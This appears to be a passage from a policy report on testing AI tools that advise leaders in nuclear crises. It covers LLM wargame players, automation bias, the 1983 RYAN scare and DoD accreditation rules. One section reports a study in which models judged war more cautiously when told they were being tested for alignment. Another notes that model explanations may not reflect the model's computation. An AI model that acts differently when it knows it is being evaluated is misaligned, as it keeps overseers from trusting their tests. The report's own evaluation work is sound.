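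Lamparth and colleagues also tested whether each team behaved consistently. Of the expert teams that made an aggressive first move, 94 per cent acted aggressively in the second, compared with 65 per cent of those that began by de-escalating. The gap was 29 percentage points for the experts and 26 for GPT-4, but only 14 for GPT-4o and 13 for GPT-3.5, so a cautious first move was a much weaker sign of later caution in those last two models.

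The result that should worry buyers most is that changing the simulated players' backgrounds made no significant difference to any action. The researchers gave each player a profession, age, gender and other attributes like those of the real participants, then varied the mix. They also found no significant difference when they described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath. An analyst who asked one of these models how a more hawkish cabinet would act would have got much the same answer as for a less hawkish one.

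All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable models to produce better discussions. The developer of a tool on sale in late 2026 would need to repeat the comparison.

### Newer models and student groups

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six much newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. Groups of students at American universities played four simulations, on the Middle East, the Arctic, Taiwan and a wildfire in the United States. Each group chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. The models picked the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 per cent in the second.

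Each menu had three to six options, so a player choosing at random would agree with the students between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. The second-round results may therefore be no better than chance.

Solopova and colleagues suggest that models' decisions diverge from people's as a crisis becomes more complicated. A simpler explanation is that their prompt gave the models a different task from the students', particularly in the second round. The students heard and discussed the first-round results before they chose again, while each model had to write its decisions for both rounds in one answer. Each model also decided for every government in the simulation, whereas each student group played only one.

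The first-round figures are also hard to interpret, because the study doesn't report how often two student groups in the same seat would agree. If they would agree half the time, a model that scores 54 per cent matches a student group at least as often as another student group would. At one point the paper describes the models as departing from "expert judgment", but the choices were made by students, from options the experts had written.

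### A simulated Russia in the Arctic

George Mason University's National Security Institute tested realism by asking specialists for their opinion. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game the institute held in November 2025 and reported in June 2026. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries played the alliance. What Wolfe calls "off-the-shelf ChatGPT 4.0", already an old model by then, played Russia. The crisis begins when a Russian drilling platform anchors in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard under naval escort.

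The model's instructions assigned weights to Russian institutions, with the greatest weight on Putin's regime, and penalized escalation based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The game's five turns covered about 24 hours in total according to the main text, but about 24 hours each according to the appendix. It is therefore unclear whether the simulated Russia built up its pressure over one day or five.

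After the game, the attachés assessed the model's behaviour, and four Russia specialists who hadn't played sent written assessments. Both groups recognised much of it. When Norway tried to board the platform, for example, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged media footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. The attachés disagreed among themselves about how to respond.

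The judges also found the simulated Russia too logical. It never made a nuclear threat or used a private channel between leaders, and some participants thought it applied pressure regardless of what NATO did. It also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms on gas shipments that Russia doesn't send there. Wolfe attributes its caution partly to the escalation penalty in the instructions. In Payne's games, which had different rules, models readily used nuclear threats. Wolfe proposes adding a profile of the leader's temperament. That might work with a newer model, but the results for the pacifists and sociopaths in the US–China game are a good reason to test it first.

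Opinions like these are good for catching mistakes, and they can establish that a simulated opponent is plausible but not that it does what Russia would do, because the same judges would find many different responses to a boarding attempt plausible. The attachés had also spent the game reacting to the model's moves, which may have made those moves feel more real.

Wolfe judges that the model "performed well" at forcing the kind of dilemmas a human team would produce, but the institute had no human team playing Russia for comparison. To test that claim, the institute could run several games with Russia specialists in the Russian seat and several with the model, remove the labels from the transcripts, and ask new judges to rate them all. If the ratings were similar, a planner could use the model as a cheaper substitute for the specialists in such games, though it could be expected to represent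 Moscow's decisions only as well as they do.

### What wargames are for

Panda and Reddie think that games played entirely by models rest on a "category error". In their view, wargames draw out human judgement in situations where people have little or no experience, such as a nuclear war between states. Analysts watch which intelligence the players discount, or whether working in a team makes them more aggressive, and the players explain their reasoning afterwards. A game between models has no human judgement to examine, so its results are about how models behave.

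The models can also write explanations of their decisions, but these are less useful than they look. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which a model's stated reasoning left out features of the prompt that had changed its answer. People also misreport their reasons, but researchers have had much longer to study how they do it.

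If Panda and Reddie are right, a simulated game would not be predictive even if it matched human players perfectly. Suppose six teams of experts play a crisis and four choose a blockade. Their debriefs may reveal why a government would find a blockade attractive. But the result does not show that governments choose blockades two thirds of the time, even if a model reproduces it.

The best argument for using simulated players that may not decide as people do is that they can still widen the range of cases planners consider. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhanced Wargaming in Multi-Domain Operations*, by Weller, Meltschack and Schwindling of the German armed forces' planning office, makes this argument despite disappointing results. In their 2024 prototype, GPT-3.5 Turbo played the side attacking the Baltic states. They found that its play was simplistic and relied too heavily on military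 action, though they suspect that the game's scoring contributed. They also found no suitable method for validating such an opponent. But they cite the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nobody, however careful, can list the things that would never occur to them. A machine that thinks differently might supply some.

People have hoped to replace human wargame players with computers for decades. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) mentions a RAND system from the 1980s in which rule-based AI players could take the place of people. Lamparth and colleagues cite historical research on early American attempts to replace human players with computer models, which led to more "rational" play and more use of nuclear weapons.

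The reply works as a defence of exploration if the models add ideas, but there is some reason to doubt that they do. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) cites evidence that a model's answers vary far less than those of human subjects, so a thousand runs may return the same few ideas. A fair test is whether the model adds more feasible moves to the planners' list than another human team would.

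Panda and Reddie would rather see language models help the people who run and play the games. Models could draft scenarios, prepare answers to questions players might ask, help a team think through an opponent's options, and look for patterns in hundreds of pages of notes. A model can do any of these jobs without deciding as a human would.

### A protocol for comparing models with people

Some developers will still claim that their simulated players decide as people do. To test that claim, the evaluator first defines whom the players should resemble, such as serving officials who have advised on a crisis. The scenarios should be new and unpublished, so that no model can have learned the answers in training. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 comparisons between models and people, only one of which used new scenarios.

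The people and the models should then get the same briefing, the same options and the same news at the same point in the game. The model also needs the instructions it will have in actual use, with no hint that this is a test, because such a hint can change its answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100, and varied the forecasts of success, public support, casualties and cost. Adding one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered their average score from 20.7 to 7.3. The chance of success had been the most important factor for 17 of the models, but with the added sentence civilian casualties became the most important for 12. The study had no human participants, so it can't show which set of answers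 is closer to how people decide.

Before anyone plays, the evaluator should write down every measure and the largest gap between simulated and human results that would count as agreement. Otherwise the developer can pick whichever measure happens to match. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) replayed a group game called Port of Mars with simulated players from four cultural types. On one measure, the four types came out in the same order as the human groups. On another, spending on "system health", the simulated groups differed although the human groups showed no significant difference. Setting the permitted gap in advance, for example at 10 percentage points, also stops small studies from gaining an advantage. If any difference short of statistical significance counted as a match, a small study would find matches more easily because small samples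 make real differences harder to detect.

The first comparison is between the averages for simulated and human teams, such as the share that choose a threat. The evaluator should also split the human teams at random and compare the two halves, because a model can't reasonably be expected to match people better than other people do. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of simulated individuals that allowed for this by having about 1,000 people answer the same questions twice, two weeks apart. The models reproduced people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did.

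The second comparison is between the spread of human decisions and the spread of simulated ones, because an average can hide the dangerous cases. Suppose nine human teams choose step 2 on an escalation ladder and the tenth chooses step 12, which starts a war. Their average is 3, so a model that always chooses step 3 has the right average but never starts a war. Running one model many times isn't the same as recruiting many people, since the differences between runs may be more like one person's changes of mind than differences between people. The evaluator should therefore vary the backgrounds of the simulated players and check whether their decisions vary with background as real people's do.

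In the last comparison, the evaluator changes one fact in the scenario, randomly assigns the two versions to human teams and model runs, and compares how people and models respond to the change. At least one of the changes tested should be one that people ignore. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects found in people. The models also produced significant effects in up to 83 per cent of the cases where people had shown none, depending on the model.

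### The same average with opposite responses

An invented example shows why a match between averages isn't enough. A rival has moved troops to a border. In half the games, the rival also sends a private message saying it wants to avoid a fight. The evaluator records the share of teams that respond with a military threat.

| | No message | Private message | Average | Effect of the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
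| Human teams | 50% | 30% | 40% | −20 points |
| Simulated teams | 30% | 50% | 40% | +20 points |

The message makes human teams less likely to threaten force and simulated teams more likely to, yet a developer could truthfully report that on average both threaten force equally often. A government that used the model to decide whether to send such a message would not send it, and would lose the benefit suggested by the human results.

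Hullman and colleagues explain the general problem. Let e₁ be the model's error with the message and e₀ its error without it. Then

model's effect = human effect + (e₁ − e₀)

The errors here are +20 and −20 points. They average zero, but they differ by 40 points, which makes a true effect of −20 points look like +20. An evaluator can rule this out only by measuring the error in each condition separately.

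With 48 human teams, as in the US–China game, and 1,000 simulated games, the evaluator would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting this 40-point difference. If the model ignored the message, the difference would be 20 points and the chance of detecting it would fall to about 30 per cent. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take about 220 human teams, or nearly 1,000 experts at the team size Lamparth and colleagues used.

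A developer who can't recruit that many people may be able to learn more from a smaller group. Hullman and colleagues describe statistical calibration, in which researchers run the model on many cases, have people answer some of them, and use the differences on the shared cases to correct the model's overall result. The people have to play the scenario both with and without the message, or the correction will miss the kind of error shown in the table. If the model predicts people's answers poorly, the method does little to reduce the number of people needed. The corrected result also still describes how experts decide in a game, rather than how leaders decide in a real crisis.

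## Testing the people and the tool together

Officials choose when to follow a tool's advice, so even an accurate tool can lead to bad decisions. They over-rely on it when they follow advice they could have recognised as wrong, and under-rely on it when they reject advice that was more likely to be right than their own judgement.

Researchers usually call over-reliance automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as relying too heavily on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. A person can make an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, or an error of omission by doing nothing because the system gave no warning. Under-reliance on software is called algorithm aversion.

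People have died both when operators relied too heavily on an automated system and when they rejected its correct output. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. The system's identification software failed, and established practice was to leave the system on its automated settings. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

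### The reliance calculation

Suppose that officials working alone judge 70 per cent of cases correctly and a tool judges 85 per cent correctly. The officials follow the tool in 90 per cent of cases when it is right and in 60 per cent when it is wrong. Otherwise they use their own judgement, which is right 70 per cent of the time whether or not the tool is. In general,

joint accuracy = t × [a + (1 − a) × h] + (1 − t) × (1 − b) × h

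where h is the officials' accuracy, t the tool's accuracy, a the share of right advice they follow and b the share of wrong advice they follow. The result is 0.85 × 0.97 + 0.15 × 0.28, or about 87 per cent. In 1,000 cases:

| | Cases | Officials right without the tool | Officials right with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 850 | 595 | 825 |
| Tool wrong | 150 | 105 | 42 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 867 |

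The officials do much better overall with the tool. But where the tool is wrong, their accuracy falls from 70 to 28 per cent, and they misjudge 63 cases they would have judged correctly alone. Readers would not see this loss if a developer published only the bottom row.

The officials also add little to the tool, which would get 850 cases right by itself. If they followed all its right advice and none of its wrong advice, they would get 95.5 per cent of cases right. Training them to trust the tool more would not achieve this, because they would also follow more of its wrong advice.

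The 85 per cent figure probably comes from ordinary cases rather than nuclear crises. If the officials' habits stayed the same, they would do worse with the tool than without it once its accuracy fell below 61 per cent. If it fell to 50 per cent, they would be right in 62.5 per cent of cases.

The assumption of independent judgement is also optimistic, because officials and software often rely on the same misleading reports. If officials working alone were right in 70 per cent of all cases but in only 40 per cent of those the tool gets wrong, joint accuracy would be about 85 per cent. Their review would then add almost nothing to the tool's own accuracy.

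### Experiments with wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether its recommendation was right.

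People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after advice from the algorithm. They did so an estimated 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. The least skilled participants, who got every practice round wrong, changed their answer over 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right.

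Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so it was reasonable for them to change their answers to follow an adviser with a good description. But because the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, even the "extensively tested" algorithm was right only about half the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what makes people defer than about how much harm deference does.

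Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were of similar age and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. After adjusting for practice scores and other differences, they estimated that cadets switched to the algorithm's answer 8 per cent of the time when it was wrong, compared with 18 per cent for the public group.

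That is encouraging, but the comparison has weaknesses. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it. Kahn and colleagues can't show that military training caused the difference. They also tested only errors of commission, because participants without advice had no chance to revise their answers.

Their finding on algorithm aversion is harder to accept. They report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of what they describe as trials in which the algorithm contradicted the participant. But the totals, 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets, are close to the number of all easier rounds with an AI adviser. Four of the nine conditions used AI, so there should be about 702 × 5 × 4/9, or 1,560, such rounds for the public and 236 × 5 × 4/9, or 524, for the cadets. If the totals do include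 every such round, a cadet who answered correctly, saw the algorithm agree and kept the answer would count as averse to algorithms.

As a rough correction, suppose the advice was right in half of these trials, and first answers were right as often as in practice (77 per cent for cadets and 52 per cent for the public). Cadets would then have rejected correct advice that contradicted their first answer in about half of cases, and the public in about 80 per cent. Wrong advice would have led cadets to abandon a correct answer in about 10 per cent of cases, and the public in about 35 per cent. On these assumptions, the cadets used both right and wrong advice better than the public did, and the published figures show only half of that advantage. The researchers could settle this by publishing separate counts for right and wrong first answers.

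The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 per cent). The public's rates were almost the same under both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In this experiment, though, the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, so a developer's unfounded claim of thorough testing might well sway cadets more than civilians.

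### Exercises with experienced players

Experienced people may distrust AI advice in a nuclear crisis. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise that the Institute for Security and Technology ran for a State Department project. Policy specialists and AI researchers advised the leader of a fictional country on adopting AI in its nuclear command system, and then on using it in a crisis. They discounted the AI tools' advice and trusted human sources more. Some were willing to leave a tool running during the crisis to see how well it performed, but not to act on its output.

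Distrust of the tools varied with the task. Most players accepted a tool meant to reduce casualties, but one that analysed escalation risk was far more controversial. Technical participants were more comfortable with software that suggested ideas for people to check than with software that confirmed ideas people already had.

This doesn't prove under-reliance. The tools were fictional and had no record of accuracy, so caution may have been the right response. Wehsener and colleagues did not measure how much players preferred human sources, and some players suspected that officials overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence. Rautenbach (2025) points out in *Play to prevent* that the exercise was not an experimental wargame, in which researchers change one condition and compare many games.

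CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on games that did include random assignment. In early 2023, 29 players with at least ten years of national security experience advised a fictional nuclear state whose rival was threatening its ally. Half knew how extensively the rival used AI, and the rest knew only that it used AI. The rival's moves followed a script and became more aggressive over three rounds, ending with conventional strikes on the players' own state.

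CSIS found no statistically significant difference in five of six comparisons, including the choice of crisis responses and the perceived risk of nuclear escalation. The exception came in the last round, when players who didn't know the extent of the rival's AI chose a stronger conventional response. CSIS suggests that uncertainty about an opponent's AI could create a new route to escalation.

Both results are fragile. With about 15 players in each group, if half of one group chose an option, more than 90 per cent of the other would have to choose it for CSIS to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Even if knowing about the rival's AI made no difference at all, six independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold would have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more observations and more varied players.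 The games also can't show how people use advice, because players had no AI tool of their own.

None of these studies gave anyone advice written by a language model. The aircraft experiments used fixed messages, whereas a language model can generate a new argument for the same recommendation when a user objects. Those arguments might increase reliance on wrong advice, but being able to ask questions might also help users find a mistake. A buyer would need to test the actual product to find out.

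### Five sources of opacity

Users can reject wrong advice more reliably if they can check the reasons for it. In the Institute for Security and Technology exercise, policymakers tended to distrust systems they found hard to understand. But Wehsener and colleagues noticed that policymakers and AI researchers meant different things by "explainability". Researchers meant technical methods for making a model's workings clearer, while policymakers often meant an expert's ability to tell them how the model had reached its conclusion.

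A tool can be opaque for several reasons, and the remedies differ.

| Source of opacity | What users can't check | Can the buyer remedy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable weights | How a very large set of learned numbers produces an answer | Only partly. Researchers can trace some of the computation, and a simpler model may be good enough for some tasks |
| Trade secrecy | Training data, built-in instructions and failed tests that the developer withholds | Yes. The contract can give an independent inspector access to them |
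| Classified data | The evidence behind an output | Partly. Reviewers with clearance can check it, but outside experts can't repeat their work |
| Silent updates | Whether today's model is the one that passed the tests | Yes. The buyer can require a fixed version and a new round of tests before any change |
| Explanations that don't reflect the computation | Whether the stated reasons had any influence on the answer | Partly. Tests can expose some false explanations but can't guarantee a true one |

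Silent updates are probably the easiest of these to prevent. When a tool runs on the developer's computers, the developer can change the model, its instructions or the documents it searches without the user noticing. A buyer can prevent this by running a fixed copy on its own machines. If that is impossible, the buyer can submit the same prompts every day and investigate when the pattern of answers changes.

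Explanations are harder to test. If a language model recommends talks "because the rival has withdrawn its ships", an evaluator can remove the withdrawal from the scenario and run the prompt many times. If the model recommends talks just as often, the withdrawal probably wasn't driving the advice, though the other facts may have been enough to support the advice without it. Attention weights don't solve the problem, because an input with a high weight may not have caused the recommendation.

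An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe the model's computation. An officer can check whether the ships really left and whether their departure is a good reason for talks. Staff should therefore treat the explanation as claims to verify, not as a record of how the model reached its answer.

Buyers should also test whether explanations improve decisions. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that explanations raise the share of right advice that officials follow from 90 to 95 per cent, and the share of wrong advice they follow from 60 to 75 per cent. Overall accuracy would fall from 86.7 to 86.4 per cent, and accuracy in cases where the tool is wrong would fall from 28 to 17.5 per cent. Users might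 still report trusting the tool more.

### RYAN and the 1983 war scare

Individual users' distrust of a tool is no protection if their organisation's procedures make them serve it anyway. In 1981 the Soviet Union began RYAN, an intelligence effort named after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence were to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise attack. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the episode in 1990, and the US government declassified most of the board's report in 2015.

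According to the board, the KGB had a computer model that combined some 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data to express Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The KGB considered 60 percent safe and 70 percent preferable. The figure had fallen to 45 percent by 1984, and the KGB would regard the Soviet Union as dangerously inferior if it fell below 40. One source claimed that the Soviet Union would strike first within weeks of falling below 40 percent.

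The index measured relative strength, so to infer the probability of an attack from it, the KGB had to assume that the United States would attack once it was strong enough. But the United States had not attacked in the early 1950s, when its nuclear advantage was much larger. The KGB also drew many of the model's factors from the Second World War, when neither side had to fear nuclear retaliation.

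Human collectors also supplied evidence. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, later published some of Moscow's instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. Officers were to count lit windows and parked cars at government buildings, watch for unusual activity at blood donation centres, and find out whether the authorities were confiding in church leaders and bankers. Gordievsky recalled that his colleagues didn't believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming details because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow could then treat the reports as confirmation.

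Such instructions can distort the picture. Suppose 20 offices each watch 20 signs, and each sign looks alarming in 5 per cent of ordinary weeks. On average, the offices will make 20 alarming observations and 380 reassuring ones every week. If officers send only the alarming ones, headquarters receives 20 warnings from around the world and no reassuring reports to weigh against them. Requiring every office to report on every sign, alarming or not, would correct this. Kahn and colleagues make the related point that procedures for using modern tools can require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, even if no individual is biased.

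Historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were in November 1983, when some Soviet forces went on heightened alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In 1984, American intelligence analysts concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. The board thought their estimates were too confident, and that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Nate Jones takes the danger seriously, while Simon Miles argues that Soviet leaders never expected an attack during the exercise. It is also unclear how much the computer's score influenced Soviet leaders. RYAN is therefore good evidence that instructions can bias the data a warning system receives, but much weaker evidence that a computer nearly caused a war.

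### Do generated futures distort judgements of risk?

Generative AI could affect leaders' judgement even if they never follow a specific recommendation. A planner can now use it to produce hundreds of detailed scenarios in an afternoon, with maps, timelines and imagined decisions by the other side. Critics call this mixture of imagination and forecast "synthetic foresight" and fear it could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous.

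Repeated exposure could make an unlikely disaster seem normal, so that planners begin to prepare for it as the expected case. Software could also attach a confident label such as "hostile" to an ambiguous act. Two governments could also react to each other's software. Suppose one government's tool estimates an 80 per cent chance of attack, so the government disperses its aircraft. The rival's tool classifies the dispersal as preparation for war, and the rival raises its alert level. The first tool then increases its estimate to 90 per cent, although the new evidence is partly a response to the government's own move.

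The worry has a plausible psychological basis. People tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it, and they often give it a higher total probability when someone breaks it into detailed cases. A planner might put the chance of nuclear use at 2 per cent, then read ten stories about how it could begin and give each a 1 per cent chance. If at most one of the stories could come true, the total is now at least 10 per cent, even though the planner has learned no new facts.

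But imagining a disaster can also make people more careful. Rautenbach describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The result shocked the participants and contributed to a shift in US policy away from the belief that leaders could control nuclear escalation. That scenario came from people rather than software, but it was vivid and encouraged restraint. The players in the Institute for Security and Technology exercise discounted AI output, which suggests that AI-generated scenarios may have less influence than critics fear.

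The argument is hard to test because a change of mind isn't always a distortion. A story may remind a planner of a real danger, in which case a higher estimate would be sensible. An evaluator can get around this by choosing the mix of stories by lottery and telling all participants so, which ensures that the mix contains no information about the crisis. Three groups would read the same crisis briefing, and two of them would then read 20 generated futures. For one of these groups, 2 of the 20 would end in nuclear use, and for the other, 12 would. The third group would read only the briefing.

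Participants would then estimate the chance of nuclear use within 30 days and recommend an action. If the group with 12 nuclear endings gave higher estimates than the group with 2, the futures would have distorted their judgement of risk. The evaluator would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of 5 percentage points, assuming individual estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points. The evaluator should also count the feasible options each person lists, because generated futures might well distort estimates of risk and still help people think of more ways out of the crisis.

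To test the loop between two governments, which this experiment leaves out, the evaluator could run two-sided games in which both teams start with the same false alarm. In some games, each team's tool would update its estimate after every move by the other side. In others, the tool would also mark which of the rival's moves might be reactions to the team's own. If the second version led to fewer alerts, developers would have a practical way to weaken the loop.

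### A trial with planted errors

Before officials rely on a tool, an evaluator should find out what they do when it is wrong. Much of the staff work that precedes a decision in a nuclear crisis has a right answer, even though the decision itself rarely has a known one. For example, staff have to work out whether two reports share a source, or whether a message refuses an offer or accepts it with conditions. The evaluator can write fictional briefing packets that contain enough evidence to answer such questions.

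Suppose each participant works through 40 packets and the tool is wrong in six of them, or 15 per cent. Every error should be one a careful reader could find.

| Planted error | Example | Evidence in the packet |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The tool reports a mobilisation | A notice shows that the troops are on a scheduled exercise |
| Omission | The summary leaves out an offer of talks | The full message contains the offer |
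| Double counting | The tool presents three reports as independent | All three cite the same broadcast |
| Outdated fact | The tool cites an order to close a border | A later document cancels the order |
| Wrong inference | The tool describes a conditional acceptance as a refusal | The message states the conditions |
| Lost label | The tool treats an invented event as real | The original document has an exercise marking |

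The evaluator should let participants see at least ten correct answers before the first error. According to a research review that Kahn and colleagues quote, people make more automation errors with a tool that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If the tool failed in the first few packets, participants would become more alert than they are likely to be after months of normal use. The evaluator should tell participants the tool's true accuracy, but not which answers are wrong.

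The trial needs four randomly assigned groups. The first works without the tool. The second sees the tool's answer together with the packet. The third records its own answer before seeing the tool's, which may reduce over-reliance but takes longer. The fourth receives the same advice attributed to a human analyst, so that the evaluator can tell distrust of AI from distrust of advice in general.

Time pressure should vary separately from everything else. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, the harder rounds combined shorter limits with poorer views of the aircraft, so the results can't show the effect of time pressure alone. In this test, each participant could have three minutes for a randomly chosen half of the packets and twelve for the other half, with three planted errors in each half.

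The group without a tool makes it possible to estimate reliance even when participants never record a first answer. If they judge independently of the tool,

share of wrong advice followed = 1 − (accuracy with the tool where it is wrong) / (accuracy without it)

With the earlier figures, this is 1 − 0.28/0.70, or 60 per cent. The evaluator should report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice and for each time limit, along with the time people took.

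The trial doesn't have to be very large. Suppose the evaluator wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 55 per cent on the packets with planted errors. If answers from the same person are correlated at 0.2, about 55 people in each of the four groups, or 220 in all, would be enough. Detecting a difference between the two time limits would take more people.

Some errors cause harm only after they pass from one office to another, so the evaluator should run a short crisis game after the packets. Rautenbach recommends games simple enough to repeat dozens or even hundreds of times, with and without AI support. In each game that uses a tool, the evaluator could plant one false statement in an analyst's summary and check whether it reaches the leader's briefing, how certain it sounds by then, and whether the leader knows that it came from AI. The evaluator can check all of this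 even though nobody can say which decision in the game was right.

All of this testing should run on an isolated network, with every document marked as exercise material, so that no planted error escapes into live operations as the exercise scenario did in 1979.

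## Deciding whether to accept a tool, and for what use

Once the tests are finished, an official can decide on accreditation. The US military's main rule for this decision is Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024). It covers models, simulations and associated data that support the department's decisions.

### Who builds the file and who signs

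Under the instruction, the department accredits a model only for a "specific intended use". The user has to describe the class of problem, how they will run the model and what type of output they expect, so a description such as "supports deterrence assessment" would not be enough.

Suppose a military command wants a simulated player to help it explore how a rival might respond to a blockade. The instruction recommends Military Standard 3022 (Department of Defense, 2008), which provides templates for four documents. The accreditation plan sets the criteria the model must meet, the verification and validation plan describes the tests, a report gives the results, and the accreditation report records the decision. Different groups normally prepare these documents at different times.

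The U.S. Coast Guard's *COMDTINST 5200.40* clearly divides the work, although the Coast Guard is outside the Defense Department. The developer builds the model and prepares its data. A verification and validation agent writes the test plan, runs the tests and reports the results to support the accreditation authority's decision.

The Defense Department's file must at least identify the model version, the intended use, the acceptance criteria, the sources and dates of the data, the test results, the known limitations and the person who made the decision. But the instruction doesn't require that person to be independent of the developer or of the office that wants the tool, so the command in the example could approve its own simulated player.

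The Department of Defense has stricter rules for models that replace live data in tests of weapons or other systems. *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.102, 2024) requires a test agency to write the accreditation plan at the start, including how much uncertainty it will accept, and to decide at the end whether to accredit the model. For programmes under its oversight, the Pentagon's operational test office reviews the test plan at least 30 days in advance and analyses the results independently. An AI tool that gives advice in a crisis would rarely fall under this manual, because it doesn't replace a live test, but a buyer could copy the procedure.

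The operational test office may soon have less capacity for such work. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives non-binding guidance on testing during development. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of an AI system may not reflect how well it performs in operation. For a tool that advises leaders in a crisis, performance in operation would mean the quality of the leaders' decisions, which is much harder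 to score than the software's answers.

### What the rules leave open

The Defense Intelligence Agency is the final authority on whether a model correctly represents "non-U.S. forces and capabilities", such as how many ships a simulated rival should have. The instruction names no authority on whether that rival's leaders would back down, so two commands could consult different specialists and approve contradictory models of the same government.

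The instruction also may not cover a language model that gives advice, because it defines a model as a representation of a "system, entity, phenomenon, or process". A simulated player fits this definition because it represents a government or a leader, but a language model that recommends private talks doesn't obviously represent anything. The department could close this gap by extending the instruction to any software whose output supports a decision.

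Manual 5000.102 relies on a cycle in which engineers predict a result, run a live test and refine the model. Nobody can rerun a nuclear crisis the way engineers can fire another missile when the first test is unclear.

The instruction also has no explicit rule about updates. Because the file identifies one version, acceptance ends, on a strict reading, when the version changes. The Coast Guard handles this better by setting thresholds in advance and requiring a new accreditation for any change that exceeds them. A review period like the one in Manual 5000.102 would be hard to fit within the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new commercial models. If evaluators submitted their test plan on the day a model was released, the review alone could take all 30 days.

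The department adjusts the amount of testing to the importance and risk of the decision. Under a similar principle in the U.S. Air Force's own instruction, confidence in models used for decisions involving human lives "must be justified". A nuclear crisis tool should therefore receive the most demanding review, but Instruction 5000.61 sets no minimum standard of evidence for it.

### Kinds of validity short of prediction

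In *Priority Challenges for Social and Behavioral Research and Its Modeling* (2018), Paul Davis and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, propose judging models of human behaviour separately on five kinds of validity: description, causal explanation, postdiction, exploratory analysis and prediction.

A model of a blockade is valid for description if it includes the actors and pressures that matter, such as the rival's trade and the factions in its government. It is valid for causal explanation if it correctly identifies why the rival would back down. It is valid for postdiction if it accounts for the outcomes of past blockades. In exploratory analysis, the analyst varies the uncertain inputs across their whole range to see roughly how the outcome depends on them.

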